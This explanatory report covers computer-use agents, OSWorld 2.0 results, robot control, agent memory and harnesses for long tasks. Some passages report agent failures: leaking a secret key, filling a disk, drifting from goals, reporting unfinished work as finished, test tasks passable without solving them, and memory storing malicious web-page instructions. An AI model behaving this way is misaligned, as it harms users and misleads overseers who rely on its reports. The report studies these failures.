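For a website, the harness can also give the model the page's code or accessibility tree. The model can then select a button by its exact name, so the click can't land a few pixels off. But this text often omits anything drawn as a picture, such as a chart or a map, and many desktop programs describe their controls poorly or not at all. The text can also be much longer than a full screenshot, which takes about 2,000 tokens at the rate Nemotron compresses pictures. The pages of business software described earlier start at 40,000 tokens.

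For repetitive work, code is the fastest method here too. Entering 300 prices through the screen might take 75 minutes, at three actions per price and five seconds per action. A short script that writes to the program's database could do it in seconds. But the program may check each price or notify the warehouse when someone presses Save, and the script would skip those steps.

The main advantage of using the screen is that developers don't have to build a connection for every application, as Franzen (2026) points out in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. OpenAI gives the example of Shield, whose agents use GPT-6 Astra to work through old administration portals for IT technicians.

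Agents mix these methods, since even an agent limited to the screen can open a terminal window and type commands. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) compared how models divided their effort on the same 108 tasks. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct requests to services, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on those and about 37% on the screen. GPT-5.5 did well when the data had a clear structure and worse when a rule appeared only on the screen. MiniMax M3 switched most between the two approaches and scored zero on 45% of the tasks. Yuan and colleagues consider such switching a cause of failure, but MiniMax M3 is also a weaker model, so it may have switched because neither approach was working.

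*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) provides one set of tools for clicking and typing, and another for running commands on the same virtual computer to inspect files and process long texts.

Agents can also save time by requesting several actions at once, for example typing a name, pressing Tab and typing an address. In Yuan and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.8 needed 103 rounds per task with this batching instead of 191 without it, and completed slightly more tasks. But if an unexpected dialog box opens after the first action, the rest of the typing may go into it.

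### OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0

The original *OSWorld* contains 369 tasks in real web and desktop applications, such as changing a setting or editing a spreadsheet. A program checks the state of the computer afterwards. According to OpenAI, its January 2025 agent completed 38.1% of the tasks, compared with 22.0% for the best earlier system and 72.4% for computer science students who had not seen the tasks before. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test.

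These tasks take a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps, and they rarely involve more than two applications. OSWorld 2.0, which the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released in June 2026, has 108 much longer workflows. A skilled person takes a median of 1.6 hours to complete one, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls. The researchers built 31 imitation web services, including email, banking and team chat, so that every agent starts from the same state. Some tasks include a simulated user who can answer questions, and others send a new message while the agent is working. Two people completed each task from start to finish to check that it could be done.

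In one task, the user asks for help submitting a travel expense claim in a system called ExpenseFlow. The agent must:

- read a guide with the account codes and upload rules;
- find receipts and tickets in the user's email, and match them to charges in a bank account;
- recover the user's employee details from an earlier claim, because the request doesn't include them;
- revise the claim when a new email changes the situation;
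- ask the user about an inconsistency in the evidence before submitting.

None of these steps is difficult for an office worker, but one wrong amount spoils the claim.

Each task has 27 checkpoints on average. Epoch AI reports binary accuracy, the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. The alternative is the partial score, the average share of checkpoints passed. An agent that passes 26 of 27 checkpoints on a task gets 96% on the partial score but 0 on binary accuracy. The difference matters in office work, where a claim with a missing receipt is usually sent back.

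Opus 4.8 had the best result at release, completing 20.6% of the tasks with a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% and scored 49.5%. Completed tasks count as 100%, so Opus 4.8 must have averaged about 43% on the rest. This suggests that most attempts stopped well before the final stretch, although Yuan and colleagues describe full completion as a hard "last mile".

It was also expensive. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt and $350 per completed task. GPT-5.5 cost about $25 per attempt and just under $200 per completed task.

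### Why the agents failed

Yuan and colleagues found that the agents forgot stated requirements, missed information that arrived midway through a task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. Few failures happened because an agent couldn't click a button or write a program. The researchers tagged each task with its difficulties, then read the records of three models to see whether the agent had reached each difficulty and failed because of it, since a low score could have another cause.

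Agents did worst on tasks with hidden state, meaning facts that the instructions leave out and the agent must find and keep track of, such as the employee details in the expense claim. They also struggled to follow many items at once and to choose between conflicting sources, such as an old purchase order and a later correction. Changes during a task caused trouble too, because agents that had read the inbox at the start tended to treat it as final.

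Visual precision was a problem in 45 tasks, such as rebuilding a part in the design program FreeCAD. On these, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 51.2% and Opus 4.7 had 43.9%. Both models scored about 49% overall, so precision was a particular weakness only for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 led by 52.0% to 43.1% on tasks that required asking the user, but there were only six of these. Another six tasks had screens that kept changing, such as a booking site with a moving pop-up window. On such screens, a screenshot is out of date by the time the agent clicks, and one moving window can make an agent fail even if it handles still pages well.

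The agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes. Yuan and colleagues expect large gains from more self-repair. That seems plausible, but an agent can only repair an error it has noticed, and the agents devoted only about a tenth of their activity to verification.

Longer tasks were much harder. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed a longer task.

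Some agents also did damage while working on their tasks. One uploaded a project to a code-sharing site along with a secret key that gave access to a service. Another noticed that the computer had only 398 megabytes free, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, and filled the disk.

### Scores since June

OpenAI later reported 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. According to Steel, which tracks published results and the conditions behind them, both are partial scores. They are therefore comparable to Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%. Comparing them with its completion rate of 20.6% would wrongly suggest that completion more than tripled in about ten weeks. Huxiu mistakenly calls Astra's 72.6% a completion rate. It also names the benchmark only as "OSWorld", where the score would look worse than an older model's 83.5%.

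OpenAI's two figures aren't directly comparable either. Astra's score covers only the offline subset of an August revision of the benchmark, presumably the tasks that need no live websites. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% on the same subset, so the gain was seven points instead of ten. In OpenAI's launch table, Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% on that subset, just behind Astra.

Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, reports both measures on its *Computer Use* results page. The table combines these figures with others from Steel.

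| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | Yuan and colleagues, June release |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Yuan and colleagues, June release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI's own run |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI's own run |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not listed | 65.7% | OpenAI, August offline subset |
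| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | 72.6% | OpenAI, August offline subset |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, August release with modified tasks and grading |

Agents have clearly improved. GPT-5.6 Sol completed about twice as many tasks as GPT-5.5, and Opus 5 completed about 50% more than Opus 4.8. The exact size of the improvement is less certain, because Snorkel AI lists another Opus 5 run, also at maximum effort with batched actions, that completed 44.3% of tasks. The two Opus 5 runs differ by 13 points, which is more than most of the differences between models. They may have used different releases of the tasks.

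The harnesses and graders also differ. Google tested Gemini 4 Argon in its own harness with batching and compaction, Meta used its own for Muse Spark 1.3, and the one OpenAI used for Astra isn't named in Steel's notes. For the few checks that need a model's judgement, Yuan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Anthropic used Opus 4.8. Those checks make up only 11.5% of the total score, so the choice of grader probably matters less than the choice of tasks.

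Neither Steel nor Snorkel AI lists an OSWorld 2.0 score for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The closest result is on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows, where Snorkel AI gives GPT-6.2 Astra 47.5% and Fable 5.2 46.9%. Yuan and colleagues note that only 34% of that test's public tasks use graphical software as the main tool, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the models operate a computer through its screen.

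### Superhuman speed

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed", Forlini reports. OpenAI also promised that it would do many everyday tasks "faster than you can". The evidence on speed is fairly good. In a simulation of working time on OSWorld 2.0, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took 75, while the median for a skilled person is about 96 minutes.

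But 40 minutes is the time for one attempt, and many attempts don't complete the task. Suppose an agent completes 40% of such tasks, roughly the rate reported for Fable 5.1, and a person needs 15 minutes to check each result. If the person must redo every failed task from the beginning, the average is 15 + 0.6 × 96, or about 73 minutes of human work per task, a saving of less than a quarter. If half of the failed work is usable, the average falls to 44 minutes. The time saved therefore depends heavily on how easily a person can find and fix the agent's mistakes.

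According to Franzen, OpenAI also presented Astra as the likely beginning of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Results on OSWorld 2.0 don't support that claim for work done through a screen. Skilled people can complete the benchmark's tasks, but the systems with the best published results leave more than half of them incomplete.

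OpenAI is now training models on the kinds of work where agents fall short. *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes a partnership with Ironclad, which makes contract management software. The two companies turn difficult contracting workflows into tasks so that models can learn a company's business rules, carry out jobs with many steps, and check the result against the original requirements. These goals closely match the failures that Yuan and colleagues recorded, in which agents forgot requirements and skipped the final check.

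A specialist partner can supply rules that an outsider would miss, such as who must approve an unusual payment term. But OpenAI uses the workflows both to train and to evaluate its models. Even if the test tasks are new, a model trained on Ironclad's software has an advantage it won't have in an unfamiliar program. The study is therefore better evidence of what a model can learn about one product than of how well it would operate the fifteen-year-old ordering program.

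### From a screen to a robot

Controlling a robot involves a similar cycle, with a camera picture replacing the screenshot and a movement replacing the click. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Its fifth attempt was very good.

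Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) reports a more systematic test. General-purpose models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and industrial tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could carry forward only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details.

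GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. In every navigation episode, all three models walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package. If those episodes all counted as successes, Astra succeeded in all 40 episodes of these four tasks and in 21 of the 60 episodes of the other six, which included chess, pouring water and carrying a box to a shelf.

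The models were much worse at putting things into household machines. In 90 attempts across all models, they got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack and no laundry into the washing machine. A dish can slip or catch on the rack, and cloth changes shape whenever the hand moves it. Computer use gives little practice at handling such objects, because a button on a screen stays the same when the pointer touches it.

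The language model's contribution to the success also depends on how it connects to the robot. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they must control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. It concluded that frontier models could not control a humanoid without such a controller. The flawless walking in the simulation therefore probably depended heavily on other software.

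Good judgement in text doesn't reliably carry over to a robot either. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on the same everyday situations, both in written questions and while controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written version, but with the robot they often misunderstood where they were or what was in front of them. Haiku 5.5, one of the smaller models, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the results don't predict how often a household robot would make such mistakes.

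## Memory that lasts beyond one session

Today's agents store most of their lasting memory as written records, like the notes and code that the models kept in the humanoid robot test. The model itself doesn't change between jobs, so all its information about an earlier job comes from records that the harness gives it.

### Where a system can keep information

The table compares five places. Weights are another name for the model's parameters.

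| Place | What is written | Who decides | How the model finds it again | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The whole current session | The harness | It is already in the input | The session ends, the text no longer fits, or the model overlooks a line |
| Compacted summary | A short version of earlier steps | A model, when the window fills up | The harness puts it at the start of the new record | It omits a detail that matters later |
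| Notes and files | Facts, plans and scripts | The model, under the developer's instructions | It opens a file by name or searches the text | The model never writes the note, or never opens it |
| Searchable store | Passages from past sessions | Usually the harness, automatically | Search by keyword or by meaning | The search returns a similar but outdated passage |
| Weights | Small changes to billions of numbers | The developer, by choosing training data | No lookup is needed | Training damages other skills, and nobody can easily remove a single fact |

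Searching by meaning relies on a separate model that converts each stored passage into an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The harness converts the new request in the same way and returns the passages whose lists are most similar to it. For two lists *a* and *b*, the usual measure of similarity is *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The measure compares only subject matter, so a rule that the user has since withdrawn can score as high as the current one.

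### Why products add records instead of retraining

In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can adapt to a user or a code base by accumulating and reusing records, without changing its weights. This suits companies that serve millions of people with one model, because a page of notes takes only a few kilobytes of storage per user, while a personal add-on of a billion parameters would take about two gigabytes.

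Retraining after each job would also work poorly. Training lightly on a single correction may change nothing, while training heavily may make the model apply the correction where it doesn't belong or forget something else. The developer would have to repeat its safety tests on every altered copy. If many users shared the updated weights, one customer's confidential prices could turn up in another's answers. A note takes effect immediately, and the user can read, correct or delete it.

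Developers learn from past work, but more slowly, by collecting data and training the next version of the model. OpenAI's work with Ironclad's contract workflows is an example.

### A rule that changes in week three

Suppose the user with the sales report now asks for one every week. In week one, the agent lists the British competitor's £35 price as $45.50, and the user tells it to leave out sales tax. At a tax rate of 20%, the price becomes £29.17, or $37.92. In week three, the user says that reports for the retail team should include tax, but reports for dealers should still exclude it. In week five, the user asks for a retail report and expects to see $45.50.

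Memory can fail first at storage. The agent may correct the report in week one and write nothing down, because the correction finished the task. It may also store the result instead of the rule. A note that the competitor charges $37.92 becomes wrong as soon as the price or the exchange rate changes. The agent may also save a malicious instruction from a web page, and Ding and colleagues warn that it may take effect long after the attacker's session has ended.

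Compaction can then lose part of the rule. If the session in week three is long, the harness may replace it with a summary that reads "User wants tax included in price reports". The retail report in week five will be right, but the next dealer report will be wrong without looking unusual. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping standing rules in a separate file and inserting them word for word after every compaction.

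Even if both rules are stored, the search may return the wrong one. The request in week five mentions competitors' prices. The note from week one reads "competitors' prices must exclude sales tax", while the one from week three reads "retail wants VAT shown, dealers don't". The older note may rank higher because its wording and subject are closer to the request's.

Updating fails when the harness adds the new rule and leaves the old one in place without a date or a link between them. *WorldMemArena* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten memory systems handle updates, and counted an update as successful only if the system kept the new information and removed or overwrote the old. The systems succeeded 53% to 59% of the time, and most of them simply added records. The criterion is strict, since a system that keeps both versions with clear dates could still answer correctly.

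Deletion is hard because information gets copied to other places. If the user asks the agent to forget the old rule, the harness may delete the note but miss an old summary and a script from week two. The script will then keep dividing every British price by 1.2 to remove the tax. Ding and colleagues find that research has concentrated on accumulating and retrieving records, with much less work on correcting them, undoing their effects or deleting them.

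### What the memory benchmarks test

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can learn how particular websites work, as an experienced colleague would, from records of up to 500 earlier jobs. Its questions cover page layouts, the effects of actions, the steps of common tasks, recurring traps, and false assumptions. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) has questions about the log of a single job, such as what had to happen before an action could succeed. WorldMemArena scores writing, updating, retrieving and using memory separately. *MemEye* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) has questions about pictures from earlier conversations. *MemoWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later compared 13 memory methods on all four benchmarks.

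| Benchmark | Questions | Size of history | Best memory system | Whole history in the context window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval-V2 | 451 | 25 million or 115 million tokens | 74.9% (smaller), 70.1% (larger) | Does not fit |
| AMA-Bench | 2,496 | 57,000 tokens on average | 57.2% | 72.3% (GPT-5.2) |
| WorldMemArena | 24,258 | 18 sessions on average | 60.2% | 69.1% (DeepSeek V4) |
| MemEye | 371 | 438 images in 221 sessions | 61.8% multiple choice, 49.4% open answers | 56.7% and 42.8%, with captions instead of images |

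The models differ between the last two columns, so the table overstates the advantage of a long context. But Zhao and colleagues compared methods on the same model, Qwen3-32B, and giving it the log directly often worked better than using a memory system. This makes sense when the history fits in the context window, because a memory system can only lose information that the model could have read directly. Liu and colleagues attribute DeepSeek V4's lead to its larger context window, which is hard to reconcile with their own figure of about 9,100 tokens per task.

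The histories in LongMemEval-V2 are far too long for any current context window. The best method stores the records as files and has a coding agent search them, which took 108 seconds per question on the smaller history and 140 on the larger. Searching by meaning took less than half a second but scored only 51.0% and 45.9%. OpenAI's Codex agent, which has no special design for memory, scored 69.9% and 68.7%, so most of the improvement over search by meaning came from letting an agent open files and use what it found to decide where to look next. The best method did worst on recurring traps, scoring 48.3% and 44.9%. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote all the final answers from the evidence found, which probably lowered every score.

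Storing more facts does not guarantee better answers. In WorldMemArena, one search system captured 86% of the facts it should have kept but answered only 51.9% of questions correctly. Another, A-Mem, captured 53% and answered 54.6% correctly. The systems often failed to retrieve the right fact or failed to use it after retrieving it. No design is best at everything either. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, a different method came first on each of the four benchmarks.

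These results come from small or older models, so they are better evidence about the designs than about what Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra could do with them.

### Searching a complete log with code

The success of file search suggests simply keeping everything and letting the agent write programs to find what it needs. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this design in July. After every action, the harness adds the action, the agent's plan and the result to a text file, which the agent can search with ordinary tools or with Python. The control was the same coding agent without the log, though it could still write its own notes and often did.

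The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 public puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. If a person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the agent needs *a*, the agent scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, capped at 115%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. The agent could take up to 500 actions in each game.

Over five runs, GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% with the log and 24.0% without it. Across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5, the log added 18 points on average. Fable 5 reached 94.6% when it could take 2,000 actions per game. Two of the models came out after the games, so their training data may have included the games, but this would also have helped them in the runs without the log.

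Further tests showed that the log helped GPT-5.5 little unless the model could process it with a program. When GPT-5.5 could only open and read the log, which ran to as many as 320,000 lines, it scored 23.1%, no better than the control. Text search raised this to 27.2%, Python to 38.3%, and permission to write files to 41.2%.

Fox and colleagues also deleted the agent's notes after every model call. The score of the agent with the log hardly changed, from 41.2% to 40.7%, while the control's fell from 24.0% to 19.9%. They then triggered compaction at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000. The agent with the log scored 44.3%, a change within the normal variation between runs, and the control got worse. They did only one run at the lower limit, but the result, like the tax rule example, suggests that a poor summary does less harm when the agent can look up the original words.

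NetHack, an old dungeon game, tests memory over a longer period because a character's death ends the game for good. An agent played five games in a row in the same dungeon, and the log carried over from one game to the next. The score estimates how often human players who get that far go on to win. With GPT-5.6, the best of the five games averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, over ten series. With Kimi K3, the figures were 11.3% and 5.1%, over fifteen series. Luck as well as learning raises the best score of five, but the agents with and without the log both had five attempts, and their scores were much closer after the first game than after the fifth.

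### Remembering pictures

A text log loses nothing in ARC-AGI-3, because the harness writes each board as a grid of characters. But a text log of photographs can lose details that the user later asks about. For example, the caption "kitchen with white cupboards" doesn't record which cupboard had the brass handle. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of memory for several kinds of media, lists at least eleven benchmarks from 2026 for image memory alone.

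Guo and colleagues removed questions from MemEye that a model could answer from the conversation or from a very short caption. They compared 13 methods, some storing the original images and others storing detailed captions. With GPT-5.4-mini, the two approaches did about equally well on questions about the general content of a scene. On questions about one particular object or person in a single earlier picture, image search scored 65.5% and the best caption method scored 44.6%. For details such as colour, texture or small print, the scores were 63.9% and 38.9%.

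The advantage disappeared when the scene had changed over time. Suppose a user sends photographs of a room before and after moving the sofa, then asks where the lamp stands now. An image search may return the older photograph, because both match the question. On questions about particular objects in changing scenes, image search scored 30% and the best caption methods 55%. The scores imply there were only ten such questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But searches across the benchmark showed the same fault of finding the right subject and missing the latest picture.

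Even with perfect memory, GPT-5.4-mini would have missed many questions. When Guo and colleagues gave it the correct images and conversation, it answered only 56% to 67% of open questions correctly, depending on how much reasoning the questions required.

They recommend keeping both the images and a text record of what has changed.

### Lasting memory in Minecraft and KiCad

*Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (Su, Li and colleagues, October 2026) describes a memory system for agents. At every step, the harness saves the screenshot, game state, action and outcome, and it keeps a text index of what happened, where and when. The agent searches the index, then opens the original screenshot. It also writes its own files of facts, plans and reusable procedures, with references to the records that support them. In one case, an agent planned to return to a sheep for food,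 enlarged the old screenshot, found that the animal was a wolf, and corrected its note.

The experiments tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, with three runs of each configuration. Of the three controls, one had no persistent memory, one used PRO-LONG's text log, and one used VISTA, which keeps screenshots but has no searchable index. All configurations used the same prompts, harness and context management. Two tasks were in Minecraft, a game of exploring, gathering materials and building. The first was to find a diamond, with 10 milestones and a limit of 12,000 steps, and the second was to defeat the Ender Dragon, with 24 milestones and a limit of 36,000 steps. Another 25 tasks were in KiCad, a program for designing electronic circuits, and were scored from 0 to 1 with partial credit.

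| GPT-6 Astra with | Diamond (of 10) | Dragon (of 24) | KiCad (average score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persistent memory | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0.267 |
| PRO-LONG | 9.3 | 11.0 | 0.375 |
| VISTA | 9.7 | 12.7 | 0.400 |
| New system, no memory between tasks | Not tested | Not tested | 0.413 |
| New system | 10.0 | 16.0 | 0.440 |

The new system also scored highest with the other two models, though its lead was smaller in KiCad and on the dragon task, where no agent defeated the dragon.

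In KiCad, most of the benefit came from better records within a task. Carrying memory from one task to the next raised the score only from 0.413 to 0.440, equivalent to completing about two-thirds of a task more out of 25. The Minecraft scores don't separate these two benefits.

Su and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. On the dragon task, GPT-6 Astra's result fell from 16.0 milestones to 9.7 without the old screenshots, 9.3 without the index, and 9.0 without the step that turns experience into general notes. They take this as evidence that every part contributes. But each reduced version did worse than PRO-LONG, which is simpler than any of them. The parts may depend on one another, or three runs may be too few to tell.

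The clearest test of lasting memory gave new agents the files of an earlier agent that had explored the same world, then asked them to mine iron, diamond or gold. They succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts with all the files, compared with 1 of 12 without any. Agents given only the files from before the earlier agent found the ore did no better than agents with no files, so the benefit came from one fact, the ore's location.

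Another test involved a kind of memory closer to skill, in which agents inherited small programs that an earlier agent had written for actions such as cutting a staircase or bridging lava. With these programs, agents needed 30% fewer steps to make an iron shield, 26% fewer to cook meat and 7% fewer to climb out of a hole, averaged over five runs each. Inherited programs could also be dangerous. One agent traced its previous death in lava to a procedure that released the "sneak" key, and disabled that procedure.

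### Handing a decision to a new session

Office work often depends more on continuing from the latest decision than on finding an old fact. In August 2026, Nie, Zheng and colleagues studied this in *AstronOS*, using software of the same name that their company, iFLYTEK, developed. The software keeps an official record of each piece of work. A model's result enters the record only after a check, and the next session starts from the current version.

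The researchers wrote ten planning tasks in which GPT-5.6 Sol had to choose changes for a software update and put them in order. Five tasks supplied all the information at once. The other five supplied it in three stages, each in a new session, and new test results could change the earlier plan. The researchers compared five ways of passing on the earlier work and ran each task three times with each method, for 150 runs in total. A program marked a run as correct only if every required part was right.

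| What the next session received | One-stage tasks passed (of 15) | Three-stage tasks passed (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| The original material, to read again | 15 | 0 |
| The full history | 14 | 2 |
| The official record, through AstronOS | 14 | 14 |
| A written summary of the last decision | 15 | 0 |
| The same decision as structured data | 14 | 0 |

The striking difference on three-stage tasks has several possible causes. AstronOS ran the sessions with different software from the other four methods, added an extra model step, and gave the model about 100,000 characters of prompts per run, compared with 17,000 to 35,000 for the others. The researchers also ran the last two methods later than the rest. Nie and colleagues acknowledge these differences and say the results apply only to the whole package.

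The failed runs also raise doubt about whether the comparison measured memory. None of the 45 runs that used re-reading, a summary or structured data produced the complete output the scorer required. Nie and colleagues describe one failure with each method, and in all three the model got the first stage right but saved no decisions in the later stages. If the model had forgotten the plan, it would probably have saved at least some wrong decisions in the right format. The simpler software may have failed to get the model to record its later decisions, which is a different problem from memory. Nie and colleagues propose a better control, in which the other software would receive exactly the same text as AstronOS.

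### Skill gained on the job

An agent with notes is more like a new employee who starts every day with an excellent handover file than an experienced one. A person who joins an insurance office may spend the first month checking every claim against the manual. After six months, they handle ordinary claims quickly and notice a suspicious one before they can say why. They have learned some facts they could write down, but practice has also changed how they see a claim, and they don't have to reread anything each morning. The agent's advantage is that a company can copy its notes to a thousand agents at once, which it can't do with an employee's experience.

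Some people think agents will have to learn by updating their weights, because some skills are hard to write down. In a 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared learning from notes to a saxophone lesson in which each student leaves after the first mistake and passes written instructions to the next. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. Some of the evidence above supports this view. Written captions leave out details of a picture, and Liu and colleagues found that memory systems were better at storing facts than at learning from experience, partly because they often omitted failed actions and feedback from tools.

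The ability to use notes also depends on a model's weights. On the dragon task, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 each reached about six milestones without memory. With the same memory system, Astra reached almost ten more, while Sol and Opus 5 each added fewer than five. Fable 5's larger benefit from notes in Slay the Spire is a similar case. But both comparisons show the value of better training before the job begins, and no model in either one changed its weights while working.

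The opposing view is that notes, files and long contexts are enough if the model uses them well. PRO-LONG's agents improved from one game of NetHack to the next with fixed weights. The Minecraft agents wrote programs that made new tasks faster, so files can hold some kinds of skill as well as facts. Records are also easier to correct than an employee's bad habits. The agent that had died in lava, for example, could disable the procedure responsible. However, most of this evidence comes from games, where the agent soon finds out whether an action worked, whereas an insurance clerk may not learn for a year that a claim was fraudulent.

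An agent can also combine the two approaches. Zeng and colleagues trained a model to predict what an agent would see next, and stored only information that the model could not recover and that was likely to matter. Across five benchmarks, this method used 54% less storage per experience than the next most compact method, and its average accuracy was slightly higher than that of any other method. A larger predictive model reduced the storage per experience further, but the model itself took up more space, so it was worthwhile only when the agent had many experiences to keep. An office agent would keep the layout of the claims form in the weights, because it is the same every time, and would store a record that one customer disputed a bill in March.

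A direct test would give two copies of the same model identical work for several months. Both would keep notes, and one would also update its weights. None of these studies ran that test or followed an employee over the same period, so they can't show how much of what a person gains in six months an agent could get from its files.

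## Keeping a long task on course

An agent with good notes still makes mistakes, and small mistakes accumulate over a long task. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task. Suppose each call is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single mistake spoils the result. The chance of success is then *p*³¹⁸, which is about 4% when *p* is 99% and 73% when *p* is 99.9%.

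An agent can gain as much by repairing its mistakes as by making fewer. If it gets a share *e* of its steps wrong but catches and fixes a share *r* of those errors, its chance of finishing a task of *n* steps is:

(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

If the agent gets 1% of steps wrong and repairs nine in ten of those errors, one step in a thousand stays wrong, and the success rate is again 73%. To finish half of its 318-step tasks, the agent would have to repair about 78% of its errors. If the checks that repair nine errors in ten also spoil one correct step in 200, the success rate falls from 73% to 15%.

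Real errors are not independent. An agent that makes no errors on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half has the same 1% average error rate but finishes half of its tasks instead of 4%. Within a task, one misread instruction can make the next two hundred steps wrong, even though each follows sensibly from the one before. Repairs aren't independent either, because a model that misunderstood the request will probably miss the mistake when it checks its work.

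Some errors also do more damage than others. As the small model's results on GAIA showed, an agent can make errors in most of its steps and still answer most questions correctly. A badly chosen search keyword wastes a few seconds, but nobody can take back a contract once the agent has sent it to the customer. A developer who can add only a few checks should therefore place them just before the steps that the agent can't undo.

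### Checkpoints, reviewers and subagents

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that kept an agent working for ten days at Salesforce, with a person checking on it once a day. The agent's task was to reproduce a published finding that reinforcement learning breaks down when a model learns from attempts made by too old a version of itself, and that a mathematical correction prevents this. The agent reproduced the finding with models of two sizes.

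A timer activated the lead model 211 times. Each time, the model read a short file describing the current state of the project, made its decisions and updated the file. The harness kept the session open until the model had done so. The file served as a checkpoint, and the model resumed from it after each of 47 context resets. It never read more than 40 lines of any log, because other sessions read the rest and summarised it.

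Before each of about forty experiments, the agent wrote a card with its hypothesis, the criteria for success, a rule for stopping early and a limit on resources. This makes it harder to decide afterwards that a poor result is good enough. The harness gave most work to a cheaper model, and a stronger one reviewed it. Work that failed review went back once with comments, and if it failed again, it moved up a level. The top level was the person, who received 25 questions in ten days.

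Reviewers started with no conversation history, so they hadn't read the reasoning that led to a mistake. In 30 reviews, they made seven critical findings. One was that the agent's new test tasks included a way to pass without solving the problem. A fresh session of the same model can still have the same blind spots, so this kind of review is only partly independent.

Nijkamp and colleagues ran one project and didn't compare their agent with one that lacked these features, so we can't tell from their account which features mattered. OpenAI's engineers reached a similar view of written guidance while building software with Codex, the company's coding agent. *Harness engineering* reports that a single large instruction file failed, and recommends that developers "give Codex a map, not a 1,000-page instruction manual". Codex also reads the application's logs, makes a fix, restarts the program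 and tests it again, in single runs that often last more than six hours.

### Drift, false completion and dead ends

Agents sometimes drift, gradually pursuing something other than the goal they were given. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones. Every model drifted to some extent, though the best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. More recently, Yu and colleagues examined a research system that used GPT-5 and found drift in about half of its reports.

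Agents also report unfinished work as finished, which Chen and colleagues list among the typical failures on long tasks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes unfinished work that went unnoticed. While translating a large program, an agent set a storage limit to a temporary value, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real one. The temporary value stayed and cut the number of file names the program could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272. All the tests passed, but real projects reached the limit. Weak tests also distort published scores. Chen and colleagues cite studies of SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, in which a substantial share of the reported solutions passed because of weak tests or leaked training data.

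Repeating an attempt is useful only if something has changed since the last one. In the Salesforce project, three worker sessions in a row ended with a training program still taking 958 seconds per step and no diagnosis. The lead model then wrote six ranked hypotheses, each with a prediction, and sent a worker new directions every half hour based on its measurements. The time per step fell to 180 seconds within one session.

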